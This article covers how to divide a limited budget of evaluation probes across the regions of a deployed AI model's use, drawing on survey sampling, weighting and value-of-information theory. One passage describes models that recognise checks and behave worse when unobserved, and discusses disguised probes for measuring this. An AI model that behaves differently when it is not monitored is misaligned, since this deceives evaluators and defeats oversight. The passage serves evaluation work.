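# Allocating evaluation effort to the least monitored behaviour of a deployed model

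## What an evaluator of a deployed model sees and what a probe adds

Once a developer releases an AI model, people use it for far more tasks than anyone can check. An evaluator, who may work for the developer, a customer or an outside body, sees records of some of that use and can pay for a limited number of extra tests. Allocating evaluation effort means deciding which tasks, languages, user groups or settings to test, and how many tests to give each. Survey statisticians have long made a similar choice when dividing a fixed number of interviews among districts. The subject also draws on sensitivity, meaning how much an estimate or decision would change if an unknown failure rate were different, and on value of information, the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. AI models add a complication because they may behave differently where someone is checking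 them.

Testing before release is not enough. Developers run most such tests in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. A model may also give different outputs for the same input.

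### Where scored records come from

A company might sell an assistant for four uses: chat in English, chat in other languages, work with tools inside customers' computer systems, and long unattended runs. Each of these is a *region*, a part of the model's use for which a separate failure rate makes sense. The *failure rate* is the share of a region's tasks that end in what the evaluator defines as failure, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file. *Operational logs* are the records of use that the company gathered before the evaluator sent any tests and without regard to the evaluator's needs. *Monitoring coverage* is the share of a region's activity that someone has recorded and scored.

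The figures below are invented, and no real evaluator has the last column.

| Region | Tasks per month | Recorded and scored | Monitoring coverage | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat in English | 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Chat in other languages | 200,000 | 400 | 0.2% | 3% |
| Tool use in customers' systems | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 6% |
| Long unattended runs | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

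An evaluator who pools the 6,460 scored records will find about 77 failures, or 1.2%, but the model fails on 3.8% of the full million tasks. The rates differ because English chat supplies 60% of the tasks but 93% of the scored records. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, warn that in systems that carry out multi-step work, an overall average mostly reflects frequent, easy cases and hides rare, severe failures. They tested their own monitoring method on synthetic audit documents and report no production data, so they offer an argument about averages without measuring how large the distortion is in practice.

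Scored records accumulate in English chat because they are easy to produce there. The exchanges are short, the text is complete in itself, and many people can judge it. Other languages need raters who speak them, and an evaluator who doesn't pay for those raters may miss weaknesses that are hidden in the overall score. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026), a small pilot of an assistant for public spaces, scored 27 answers each in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The overall average was 23.15 out of 24, but one Cantonese answer scored 15, while no Mandarin or English answer scored below 19. One answer is weak evidence of a problem with Cantonese, especially since the question was also among those with emotionally charged wording. The right region to examine could be defined by language, tone or both, and every finer division leaves fewer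 records in each part.

With tool use, the developer may hold no record at all. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, through which customers' software sends requests to its models, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from those logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the strictest arrangement, under which the company does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. The company has also developed automated checks across related interactions that return a limited signal about the kind of risk without showing its staff the content. This signal may help stop misuse, but it does not give an evaluator a transcript to score.

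Even where records exist, they may show only parts of a task. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how its models were used but could not reliably link separate API requests into sessions. It could examine single tool calls (a command, a message or a file edit) but not the sequences they formed. It also could not tell whether a financial trade the model ordered had gone through. An evaluator in that position can judge whether a step looks reasonable but not whether the task succeeded.

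Long unattended runs combine these difficulties and add their own. They are rare in some products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one turn in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes in early January 2026, so a random sample would contain few long turns. People are also less likely to observe long runs. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of API tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones, and it treats both figures as upper bounds. Scoring is also slow. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of the cost of lengthy tasks, of logs scattered over many machines and of missing "ground truth", the correct result against which to judge the output. Rao and colleagues add from the literature that ground truth often arrives late or never.

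A *blind spot* is a region that matters to the model's use but has little or no monitoring coverage. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses a similar definition: situations that the audited system will often enter but that existing logs, perhaps from an older version or from human operators, rarely contain. Blind spots differ between observers. A customer may hold complete records of tool use that the developer never sees, while the developer can compare thousands of customers. Outside evaluators usually have less information than either. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to the most capable internal models of four developers and to non-public information about their use, which its *Progress Report* (2026) calls "unprecedented".

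Li and colleagues note that if the process that generates the logs never reaches a situation, collecting more logs from the same process will not fill the gap. A *probe* is a test query or test run that the evaluator chooses, pays for and scores. The evaluator can use it to test situations missing from the logs, build it around a task with a known correct result, keep the complete record and repeat it. A long run may take hours of computing and expert attention. Because a probe only imitates real use, its value depends on how closely the test task resembles what customers do.

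### Two meanings of "least monitored"

"Least monitored" can mean that few observations exist. For example, the model runs the same way when chatting in a rarely used language as in any other, but hardly anyone has scored its answers. The remedy is to collect more observations. If the evaluator samples probes at random from tasks typical of that region of behaviour, they can use ordinary statistics to predict how the uncertainty will shrink.

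The phrase can also mean that nobody checks the system in that region, and that it may behave differently for that reason. The *response to monitoring* is the difference between how the system behaves where someone checks it and where no one does. Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected when they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they operate differently in deployment. This finding doesn't show how large any difference is, but it means that even a large sample may not measure the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks when it can recognise a check and on 4% when it cannot. Ten thousand recognisable probes will estimate the 1% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but they won't reveal the 4% rate.

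More probes of the same kind do not help here. The evaluator needs to observe how the system behaves when there is no sign of a check, for instance by using probes it cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or by giving it the same tasks with and without such signs. The evaluator could also check the region permanently. That may improve the behaviour, which could be the better outcome for the user, but it does not measure how the system behaved before the checks began.

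A shortage of data and a response to monitoring need not occur together. An evaluator may have thousands of scored records of English chat and still miss a response to monitoring, if the model can tell a test question from a real one. A simple program that sorts letters by language may have almost no records from one office and be unable to respond to checks. Long unattended runs may have both problems, and an evaluator who addresses only the shortage of data will collect the wrong kind of evidence.

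### What the evaluator wants to learn

Where probes should go depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To estimate the average failure rate, an evaluator sends most probes where traffic is heavy and outcomes vary, because errors there affect the average most. To find a failure so that the developer can repair it, the evaluator sends them where failures seem most likely, even if the region is small. To decide whether to restrict a use, the evaluator sends them where the result could change that decision.

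Suppose the company in the invented deployment will switch off any use whose failure rate exceeds 5%. Tool use fails 6% of the time, which is so close to the limit that it could take hundreds of probes to decide whether to switch it off. Long runs fail 20% of the time, so a few dozen probes would be enough. English chat already has enough records to establish that its rate is far below the limit, so more probes there would refine the average without changing the decision. The formulas for dividing a budget among regions use these differences.

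Evaluators often want to reuse a sample they collected for another purpose. For example, an evaluator who has been searching for failures may also need to know how often the model fails overall, but can't estimate that rate from the raw results.

### Weighting a sample that the evaluator chose

Suppose the evaluator suspects that long runs fail more often and uses 100 of 200 probes to test them, although they account for only 10% of tasks. For the other 100 probes, the evaluator picks tasks at random from the remaining 90%. At the rates in the table, about 20 of the long runs and about 2 of the other tasks will fail. The raw failure rate is then 22 out of 200, or 11%, which is nearly three times the true average. The logs had the opposite bias and understated the average.

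*Inverse-probability weighting* repairs this by counting each result in inverse proportion to the chance that its task had of entering the sample. Where the evaluator samples by region, the weight is

weight = (region's share of traffic) ÷ (region's share of probes).

A long run therefore counts as 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2, and any other task as 0.90 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8. The estimate becomes

(20 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.8) ÷ 200 = 7.6 ÷ 200 = 3.8%,

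which matches the true average. A real sample would scatter around that value, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing the probes in proportion to traffic, 20 to the long runs and 180 elsewhere, would have given almost the same precision for the average. It would have left the failure rate of the long runs themselves with a standard error of about 9 points instead of 4. With these numbers the targeting costs the average almost nothing, though other numbers can make it expensive: each failure outside the long runs now moves the estimate by 0.9 points, and each failure inside them by only 0.1.

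Li and colleagues use the same ratio for agents that move through a sequence of situations, dividing how often the audited system would visit a situation by how often that situation appears in the combined logs and probes. They note that this requires the sample to have some chance of including every situation the system can reach in use. If the long runs had neither records nor probes, the denominator would be zero, and no amount of English chat could substitute for them without a further assumption.

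The evaluator also has to know the traffic shares, which depend on what is counted. Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual API tool calls, and acknowledges that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in a row. One long run might be a single task but several hundred tool calls. An evaluator who wants a failure rate per task has to compute the weights from shares of tasks.

Within each region, the evaluator must also select runs at random with known probabilities. If the evaluator picked the 100 hardest long runs imaginable, a weight of 0.2 would correct for the size of the group but not for its bias towards hard runs. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) rightly warns against reading its audit's counts as estimates of how common problems are. The audit assigned a review status to its entire collection, so the total was known,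 but reviewers received material according to risk. User complaints are also likely to be unrepresentative. A participant in the NIST workshops expected automated requests for feedback to draw answers, if any, only from people who were unhappy.

Evaluators can also weight operational logs, but weighting adds no information. The ten scored long runs in the table would have to represent 100,000 tasks, and one more or one fewer failure among them would change the overall estimate by one percentage point. Probes on long tasks make the estimate depend less on those ten records.

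The example assumed that the evaluator had good reason to suspect the long runs. Targeting probes well requires some knowledge of where behaviour is bad or uncertain, which is what the probes are meant to supply. Li and colleagues face a version of this problem because the best places for their probes depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, which they must estimate. They work in rounds, revising the estimates after each batch, and for an action absent from the data they begin by treating every possible next situation as equally likely. A poor initial estimate can persist if nothing makes the evaluator check it again. If the true failure rate on long runs is 20%, all ten scored long runs will succeed about one time in nine. An evaluator who then sends probes only where the observed failure rate is highest will probe tool use instead of the long runs, and will keep recording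 a failure rate of zero for the worst region in the deployment.

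## How theory divides a fixed budget of probes

Survey statisticians divide a sample among regions according to how much one more observation in each would reduce the error of the final estimate, rather than according to the observed failure rate. That reduction depends on the region's share of traffic, how much its outcomes vary, and how many results the evaluator already has from it. The formulas are short, but they require inputs that an evaluator rarely knows.

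### The variance of a stratified estimate

A *stratified estimate* is an average of the failure rates measured in each region, weighted by the region's share of traffic, W. Survey statisticians call a region a stratum. For each region, p is the true failure rate and n is the number of probes the evaluator sends there.

To find the error of this estimate, score each probe 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The *spread* σ of a region is the standard deviation of these scores, which equals √(p(1 − p)). If the evaluator picks the n tasks independently and at random, their average has a variance of σ²/n. Multiplying the average by W multiplies its variance by W², and the variances of independent estimates add up. The variance of the whole estimate is therefore

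variance = Σ W²σ²/n,

where Σ means the sum over all regions. The square root of the variance is the standard error.

The spread grows much more slowly than the failure rate. A region that fails 2% of the time has a spread of 0.14, and one that fails 50% of the time has a spread of 0.5, so a failure rate 25 times as high gives only 3.6 times the spread. Above 50%, the spread falls. It is zero in a region where the model always fails or never fails, because every probe there gives the same result.

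As with inverse-probability weighting, every region needs at least one result, or at least two if the evaluator wants to estimate the region's spread from the sample.

### Neyman's rule

Suppose the evaluator can afford N probes in total. One more probe in a region lowers that region's term from W²σ²/n to W²σ²/(n + 1), a reduction of about (Wσ/n)². If this reduction is larger in one region than in another, the evaluator can lower the total variance by moving a probe from the second region to the first. No such move helps once Wσ/n is the same everywhere, so the best allocation makes n proportional to Wσ:

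n = N × Wσ ÷ ΣWσ.

Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, derived it for surveys of districts. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, point out that the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff had the idea first and that Neyman did not acknowledge him. Neyman's formula also corrects for samples that cover much of the population, but an evaluator with a few hundred probes and a million tasks can ignore this correction.

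Neyman spends much of his paper arguing against choosing a "typical" sample by hand. The statisticians Gini and Galvani had picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts to represent the 1921 census, so that the averages of seven characteristics matched the national averages. Other characteristics often matched poorly. An evaluator who picks typical prompts by hand runs the same risk, and the variance formula does not apply to such a sample.

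The variance is (ΣWσ)²/N with Neyman's allocation and ΣWσ²/N with *proportional allocation*, where n is proportional to traffic. The two are equal when all regions have the same spread, so the possible gain depends on how much the spreads differ. They can differ greatly on language-model benchmarks, because a model may solve some tasks every time and others about half the time. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, calculated that with known spreads, the best allocation would cut the variance of a benchmark score to about 40% of what equal repetition gives. When they had to estimate the spreads from a first batch of runs, their method cut it only to between 66% and 87%, depending on the budget.

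Probes may also differ in price. If a probe costs c, the evaluator compares the reduction in variance per unit of money, (Wσ/n)²/c, and n becomes proportional to Wσ/√c. Mendelson and Elliott (2026), in *Bayesian optimal sample design for surveys with heteroscedasticity*, cite a 1977 text by Cochran for this extension. Adjusting for cost can leave poorly monitored regions with fewer probes. Scored records of long unattended runs, for example, are scarce because they are expensive to produce, and the same expense reduces those runs' share of the probes.

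The formulas rarely give whole numbers. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (2020) notes that rounding the results and adjusting them to fit the budget does not always produce the best allocation. An exact method assigns probes one at a time, always to the region where the next probe reduces the variance most. This is equivalent to the procedure the United States uses to assign seats in Congress to the states.

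A region can be as small as a single test item. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, derived a rule of this kind for choosing which items to label when testing a classifier, such as a filter for offensive tweets. If fewer than 7% of the tweets are offensive, a random sample contains few of the cases that matter. Under their rule, an item is more likely to be selected the more it is expected to contribute to the error, and some items are always selected. In a related method, Active Testing, the evaluator revises the choice as labels arrive.

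All these formulas assume that probing one region doesn't affect the others. That assumption fails for an agent whose early actions determine which situations it faces later, so Li and colleagues use a more elaborate method to allocate whole runs.

### Counting the records that already exist

If a region already has m scored records, its term in the variance becomes W²σ²/(m + n), and one more probe reduces it by about (Wσ/(m + n))². The evaluator should send probes wherever this reduction is largest until it is equal in every region that receives any. Where the existing records have already pushed the reduction below that common level, the region gets no probes. The rule is therefore

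n = max(0, kWσ − m),

where the evaluator chooses k so that the probes add up to the budget. In practice, the evaluator divides the total of records and probes by Neyman's rule, removes any region that already has more than its share, and divides what remains among the others, repeating this if necessary.

Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R*, built this calculation into a software package for surveys that collect data in several waves. In their small example, 40 measurements are divided among three species of iris. The best division would be 19, 12 and 9, but the first wave took 7, 7 and 16. Since the third species has too many, they divide the remaining 24 between the first two, for totals of 15 and 9. The next ten measurements are therefore split 8, 2 and 0. The final estimate is less precise than the ideal division would have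 given, because seven measurements that should have gone to the first two species had already gone to the third.

In that example, every measurement counts in full because the surveyors drew the flowers at random within each species. Operational logs may not be random samples. The rule is valid only if the logs are a fair sample of the region's tasks and still describe the current model. Logs of tool use are not a fair sample if they come only from customers who let the developer keep transcripts and those customers' tasks are unusual. Logs of English chat no longer describe the current model if the developer has since changed it in a way that affects its failure rate.

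The evaluator must also intend to use the logs in the final estimate. Mendelson and Elliott assume that pilot data serve only to plan the main study. An evaluator who treats logs this way can use them to guess the spreads but should set m to zero.

### An example with 600 probes

Suppose the company from the earlier example can pay for 600 probes, and its traffic is instead 70% English chat and only 2% long runs. The example assumes the failure rates, which a real evaluator would use the probes to estimate.

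| Region | Traffic share W | Assumed failure rate | Spread σ | Scored logs m | Probes: Neyman's rule | Probes: counting logs | Probes: counting logs and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat in English | 0.70 | 2% | 0.14 | 2,000 | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat in other languages | 0.20 | 5% | 0.22 | 300 | 142 | 169 | 0 |
| Tool use | 0.08 | 20% | 0.40 | 20 | 105 | 324 | 222 |
| Long unattended runs | 0.02 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 33 | 107 | 378 |

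At these rates the model fails on 5% of all tasks. Under Neyman's rule, an estimate of this overall failure rate from the probes alone has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. Proportional allocation would assign 420, 120, 48 and 12 probes to the four regions and give a standard error of 0.83 points. It would need about 730 probes to match Neyman's rule. Assigning 150 probes to each region would give a standard error of 0.92 points.

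Neyman's rule assigns more than half of the probes to English chat, where the model fails least often. That region is so large that its failures still amount to 1.4% of all tasks, compared with 1.0% for failures in the long runs. In discussing a survey of Polish workers, Neyman similarly warned against leaving out districts where workers make up only 5% of the population. Together, he wrote, those districts may contain as many workers as the industrial ones, and the workers' families there may live differently.

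If the evaluator counts the logs, there are 2,920 results to divide, made up of 2,320 records and 600 probes. Neyman's rule would assign 1,559 results to English chat, which already has 2,000 records, so the evaluator sets it aside and divides the other 920 results among the remaining regions as 469, 344 and 107. Subtracting the records those regions already have leaves 169, 324 and 107 probes. The standard error, based on logs and probes together, is 0.36 points. It would have been 0.44 if the evaluator had followed the first division and added the logs afterwards.

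The allocation changes again if the evaluator wants to estimate the average harm per task. Suppose one failure in tool use does as much damage as 10 failures in chat, and one failure in a long run as much as 50. Each region's Wσ is then multiplied by its harm weight, which is 1 for both kinds of chat, 10 for tool use and 50 for long runs. Both kinds of chat already have more records than this estimate requires, so 222 of the 600 probes go to tool use and 378 to long runs. Compared with the previous division, the standard error of the harm estimate falls from 7.5% of its value to 4.8%, while that of the average failure rate rises from 0.36 to 0.40 points.

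Neyman's original formula has no term for monitoring coverage. It gives English chat 320 probes, although English chat already has 2,000 records, and gives the long runs, which have none, only 33. A thinly monitored region gets extra probes only when the objective includes existing data or harm. Even then, scarcity of data is only one factor. When the evaluator counts logs but not harm, tool use gets three times as many probes as the long runs because it has four times the traffic, even though it has 20 records and they have none.

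Cost can reverse the effect. If a long run costs 16 times as much as any other probe, and the evaluator ignores logs and harm, a budget worth 600 ordinary probes covers 275, 122 and 90 probes in the other three regions and 7 long runs. With only seven long runs, the standard error of their failure rate would be about 19 percentage points. An evaluator who needs to know that rate has to set a minimum number of long runs, because the formula minimises only the error of the average.

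The allocation also depends on the assumed failure rates. If the evaluator had guessed that long runs fail 2% of the time instead of 50%, counting the logs would have given those runs 33 probes instead of 107. Neyman warned that a mistaken adjustment can produce a larger variance than proportional sampling. One remedy is to sample in waves and recalculate the spreads after each. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) reports that two to six waves have been useful in practice.

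Small departures from the best division raise the standard error only slightly. In this example, an allocation halfway between proportional and Neyman allocation would have a standard error of 0.76 points, against 0.75 at the optimum. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, proves that precision changes little near the optimum for compromises of this kind. An evaluator can therefore move some probes to a region of special interest without losing much precision in the average.

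Mistaking old logs for current ones can do far more harm. Suppose an update has raised the failure rate in English chat from 2% to 4%. The 2,000 old records still give a rate of about 2%, so the estimate for the whole deployment is 1.4 points too low, nearly four times the standard error that the formula gives. The 600 probes will not reveal the change, because the evaluator has sent none of them to English chat. About 94 random probes of the current model would have estimated the new rate as accurately as all the old records. An evaluator who suspects such a change can give the old records less weight or leave them out.

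### When targeting does not help

Neyman himself recommended proportional allocation for samples whose later use nobody can foresee. Gini and Galvani, who were preserving census records, couldn't know which characteristics future researchers would study. Evaluators who reuse a sample for later questions face much the same problem.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reaches a related result for studies in which people compare answers from two models. Prompts fall into types, each with a traffic share W and a margin δ, which is the share of people who prefer the second model minus one half. The evaluator has B judgments to allocate and wants to detect any difference between the models, measured as ΣWδ².

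In Lee's proof, an adversary sees the allocation and then chooses which prompt types contain the difference. For one type, n judgments provide evidence roughly proportional to nδ². The adversary therefore does best by placing the whole difference in the type with the lowest n/W, meaning the fewest judgments relative to its traffic. To limit the damage, the evaluator must make the lowest n/W as high as possible. The traffic-weighted average of n/W is always B, so the lowest value cannot exceed B. Proportional allocation gives every type an n/W of B, so it is *minimax-optimal*, meaning that no other allocation has a better worst-case guarantee, up to constant factors.

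In the 600-probe example, Neyman's rule gives English chat an n/W of 320 ÷ 0.70 = 457, compared with 600 under proportional allocation. An adversary would therefore hide the difference in English chat. If the evaluator applies the same reasoning to existing records, the best protection is to add probes until the combined totals of records and probes match the traffic shares, which takes 44, 284, 214 and 58 new probes. The long runs get more probes than under Neyman's rule, but fewer than when the evaluator counts the logs and minimises the variance.

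This result is consistent with Neyman's rule, which also gives proportional allocation when people's preferences are close to even, because every prompt type then has a spread of about 0.5. Failure rates of 2% and 50% have different spreads, and an evaluator who has some idea of them does not have to plan for the worst possible arrangement. Lee's model also limits each margin to 25 percentage points, so a type with 2% of traffic can contain the whole difference only if that difference is small.

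Lee describes the theorem as a result about "diffuse" signal, where all prompt types are similarly informative. But the adversary in the proof concentrates the signal in one type. The diffuse case needs no adversary, because if each judgment is equally informative whichever prompt type it comes from, all allocations do equally well.

Targeting can help when a few prompt types contain most of the difference. Lee analyses a two-stage method in which the evaluator first collects a small, equal number of judgments for every type, then uses the rest of the budget on the 10% to 30% of types with the largest estimated margins. Targeting helps only if the budget is large enough to leave judgments for the second stage and the selected types contain more than about 1.5 times their proportional share of the total squared margin (more than about 30% for the top fifth of types).

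The first condition requires many judgments. Lee recommends at least 10 log(m) per type in the first stage, where m here is the number of types. With natural logarithms and 20 types, that is 30 judgments each, or 600 in all, which would use up the whole budget of the earlier example. The second condition can too easily appear to be met by chance, because the evaluator can check it only with estimated margins. If two models were equally good on every type and the estimates differed by chance alone, the top fifth of a large set of types would still contain about 65% of the total.

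In Lee's simulations, as the theory predicts, the two-stage method detected concentrated differences more often than proportional allocation did, and diffuse ones less often. Lee then applied both methods to samples of existing human judgments. On Chatbot Arena, where users enter their own prompts and vote on the answers, the two-stage method did no better on average and sometimes did worse. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models. Lee considers even this gain meaningful, but both methods missed nearly all the differences, and the test would report a difference about 5% of the time even between identical models.

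In such cases the evaluator needs more judgments or a test that produces larger margins. If 56% of people prefer one model, Lee's formula requires about 731 judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. Lee recommends that an evaluator who can't collect that many report the comparison as underpowered, since failing to find a difference would be weak evidence that the models are equally good.

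## When a probe is worth its cost

The formulas for dividing a sample minimize the error of an estimate for a given budget, but they don't show whether the reduction in error is worth the money. To judge that, the evaluator has to know which decision the result will inform and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard, in *Information Value Theory* (1966), showed how to calculate the value of information from these inputs.

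### Putting a price on an observation

Suppose a company must decide whether to keep an agent running in one region or restrict it. Keeping it running until the next review is worth 10, say in thousands of dollars. There is a 20% chance that the region is bad, which would cause a loss of 30. Keeping the agent running is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 on average, and restricting it is worth 0, so without further evidence the company should keep it running.

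The *expected value of perfect information* is what the company would gain on average by learning for certain whether the region is bad. With that knowledge, it would get 10 by keeping a good region and 0 by restricting a bad one. The average is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 4 more than the company expects now. It can therefore turn down any test that costs more than 4, however accurate.

Real probes leave some doubt about whether a region is good or bad. The *expected value of sample information* is the average gain from deciding after a particular batch of probes rather than without it. Suppose the model fails on 1% of tasks in a good region and 15% in a bad one, and the evaluator flags a region if the model fails any of ten probes. The evaluator will then flag a bad region with a probability of about 0.8 and a good one with a probability of about 0.1.

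A flag appears 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of the time. It raises the probability that the region is bad to two thirds, so keeping is worth −10 and the company should restrict. If there is no flag, the probability falls to about 5% and keeping is worth 8.4. The company can therefore expect 0.76 × 8.4 = 6.4, so the batch is worth 2.4. The batch is worth less than perfect information because it misses some bad regions and leads the company to restrict some good ones. Each kind of error lowers the expected value by 0.8.

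Larger batches make fewer errors but cost more. The table assumes that each probe costs 0.05.

| Probes | Failures at which the company restricts | Expected value of the sample | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 3 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Of these batches, the one with 20 probes gives the largest net gain. The company can do slightly better by running ten probes first and adding another ten only if exactly one fails, which gives a net gain of about 2.3. After ten successes, a second batch would be worth about 0.4, less than its cost of 0.5. *Identifying key parameters in cost-effectiveness analysis using value of information* states the same stopping rule for medical research, which is to decide on the evidence available if more research is not worth its cost.

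Often several things are unknown. The *expected value of perfect information about one unknown*, x, is

E over x of [max over actions of E(value | action, x)] − max over actions of E(value | action),

where E means an average. For each possible x, the evaluator averages over everything else, picks the best action, and then averages the results over x. Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007), in *Calculating Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information in Cost-Effectiveness Models*, set out these two nested averages because published studies had computed the quantity in different ways.

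In the example, suppose the loss from a bad region is equally likely to be 15 or 45. If the company learned only the size of the loss, keeping the agent running would be worth 7 or 1. The company would keep it running either way, so learning the size is worth nothing, even though one loss is three times the other. Learning whether the region is bad is still worth 4.

### Unknowns that cannot change the decision

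In one traditional approach to sensitivity analysis, analysts look for a threshold at which the best choice changes. In the example, the company should restrict once the probability of a bad region exceeds one third. Analysts using this approach call a decision sensitive to an input if the input is likely enough to lie beyond the threshold (Felli and Hazen, 1999, *A Bayesian approach to sensitivity analysis*).

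In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) objected to sensitivity measures that count how often the decision would change but ignore how much the change would gain. An unknown with a 40% chance of changing the decision for a gain of 0.1 has an expected gain of 0.04, while one with a 2% chance of changing it for a gain of 100 has an expected gain of 2. They proposed using the expected value of perfect information instead, because it combines the probability with the gain. By this measure, an unknown matters only if some plausible value of it would change the decision.

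In a second region, staff review the agent's work before anyone relies on it. This region has a 50% chance of being bad, but a bad region causes a loss of only 8. Keeping the agent there is worth 10 if the region is good and 2 if it is bad. The company should keep the agent running in both cases, so probes have no value for this decision.

Yet the second region's failure rate is more uncertain. If the possible rates are again 1% and 15%, the standard deviation of the evaluator's belief is 7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 in the first region. With equal traffic, variance-based allocation would give the second region about 1.4 times as many probes.

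The value of zero depends on the available choices. If the company could also repair the region for 3 and avoid the loss of 8, repairing would be worth 7, while keeping the agent as it is would average 6. The company would therefore repair without further evidence. Knowing whether the region needed repair would then be worth 1.5.

### Information gain and decision value

Some evaluators choose the probes from which they expect to learn most. *Information gain* is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when two possibilities are equally likely. The flag from ten probes has an information gain of 0.28 bits in the first region and 0.40 bits in the second. An evaluator who maximises information gain would start with the second region, even though the result there can't affect the decision.

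Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use information gain to check whether a formal mathematical statement means the same as its English original. They send each probe to the type of error where they expect it to reduce entropy most, and use weights for the types only to break ties. They report matching the detection accuracy of equal allocation with about a third of the probes. Their rule suits a search for errors of any kind, but it doesn't include the losses those errors would cause, so it can't show which error would justify a different action.

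In *UPLIFTMEM*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) chose probes by decision value instead. Their agent stores notes from past tasks, and a small model selects a set of notes to supply with each new task. Ordinary use shows results only for the selected set, so the small model may keep underrating a useful set that it doesn't select. The researchers therefore ran extra tasks during training with sets the model had not selected.

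To value these runs in advance they used a *surrogate*, a cheap model that predicts the outcome of probes not yet run. For a choice between two sets, let μ be the estimated difference in their value and s the standard deviation of the change that the probe is expected to make to that estimate. If both the uncertainty and the noise are normally distributed,

expected value of sample information = s × [φ(t) − tΦ(−t)], with t = |μ|/s,

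where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With s = 1, a probe is worth 0.40 when the two sets look equally good, 0.08 when they differ by 1, and less than 0.01 when they differ by 2.

Liang and colleagues prove that information gain and decision value rank probes in the same order for a single comparison. Across different comparisons, the rankings can differ because decision value also depends on the current margin and the stakes. An observation that reveals a continuous quantity exactly has infinite information gain but finite decision value.

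The researchers added a probe only if it raised the expected gain, summed over the choices it could inform, by more than its cost, so they could stop before using the whole budget. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they compared ways of choosing the same number of probes. After 50 probes, the agent had solved 48% of test tasks with this rule and 42% with random probing. The rule also did better than choosing probes by information gain at every budget. These percentages count a task as solved if any version of the small model so far had led to success, so they can't fall as probes are added. After 200 probes, the latest version earned an average reward of 0.694, against 0.670 with random probing.

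These comparisons used equal numbers of probes, so they test which probes to choose but not when to stop. The researchers used the results as training feedback to improve the small model, then measured how well the agent performed. They did not test whether the rule helps an auditor, who uses probes to judge a system as it stands.

### Observations that are useful only together

A *greedy* evaluator values one probe at a time, runs the best, and stops when none is worth its cost. This can miss a batch of probes that is worth running. Suppose the region has a 10% chance of being bad, with failure rates of 5% if it is good and 15% if it is bad, and the original gain of 10 and loss of 30. One failed probe raises the probability of a bad region to 25%. Keeping the region unrestricted is still worth 2.5, so no single result can change the decision, and the first probe is worth nothing on its own.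 But a batch of 20, after which the company restricts the region if at least four fail, is worth 0.56. If probes cost 0.01 each, the batch costs only 0.20, but the greedy evaluator never runs it because the first probe isn't worth 0.01 by itself.

The value of one kind of observation can also depend on another. Liang and colleagues describe two measurements, one of which equals the quantity of interest plus an error, while the other equals the error alone. In an audit, the first could be an automatic grader's score for a region, and the second a test of the grader on answers of known quality. The grader test alone gives no information about the region, but an auditor can use it to correct the score.

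Suppose keeping is worth 10 more than restricting on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the grader's error has the same standard deviation. By the formula above, the grader's score alone is worth 0.25, the test of the grader alone is worth 0, and both together are worth 0.83. If each costs 0.3, a greedy evaluator runs neither, although the pair would give a net gain of 0.23. Valuing pairs and batches would avoid this, but 100 candidate probes form 4,950 pairs, so it is more practical to value a few combinations that make sense together, such as a grader's scores and a test of that grader.

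### Choosing among models when the scores are doubtful

A company that pays for several language models has to decide which one handles each type of work. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies how much evidence this decision needs. Given a table of each model's average quality on each type of work, software can find the best assignment within a budget. A table built from the company's logs can be wrong for two reasons. The router, the software that picks a model for each request, may have sent some models easier requests. And the recorded score may differ from what the company values, for example because an automatic judge gives long answers higher scores.

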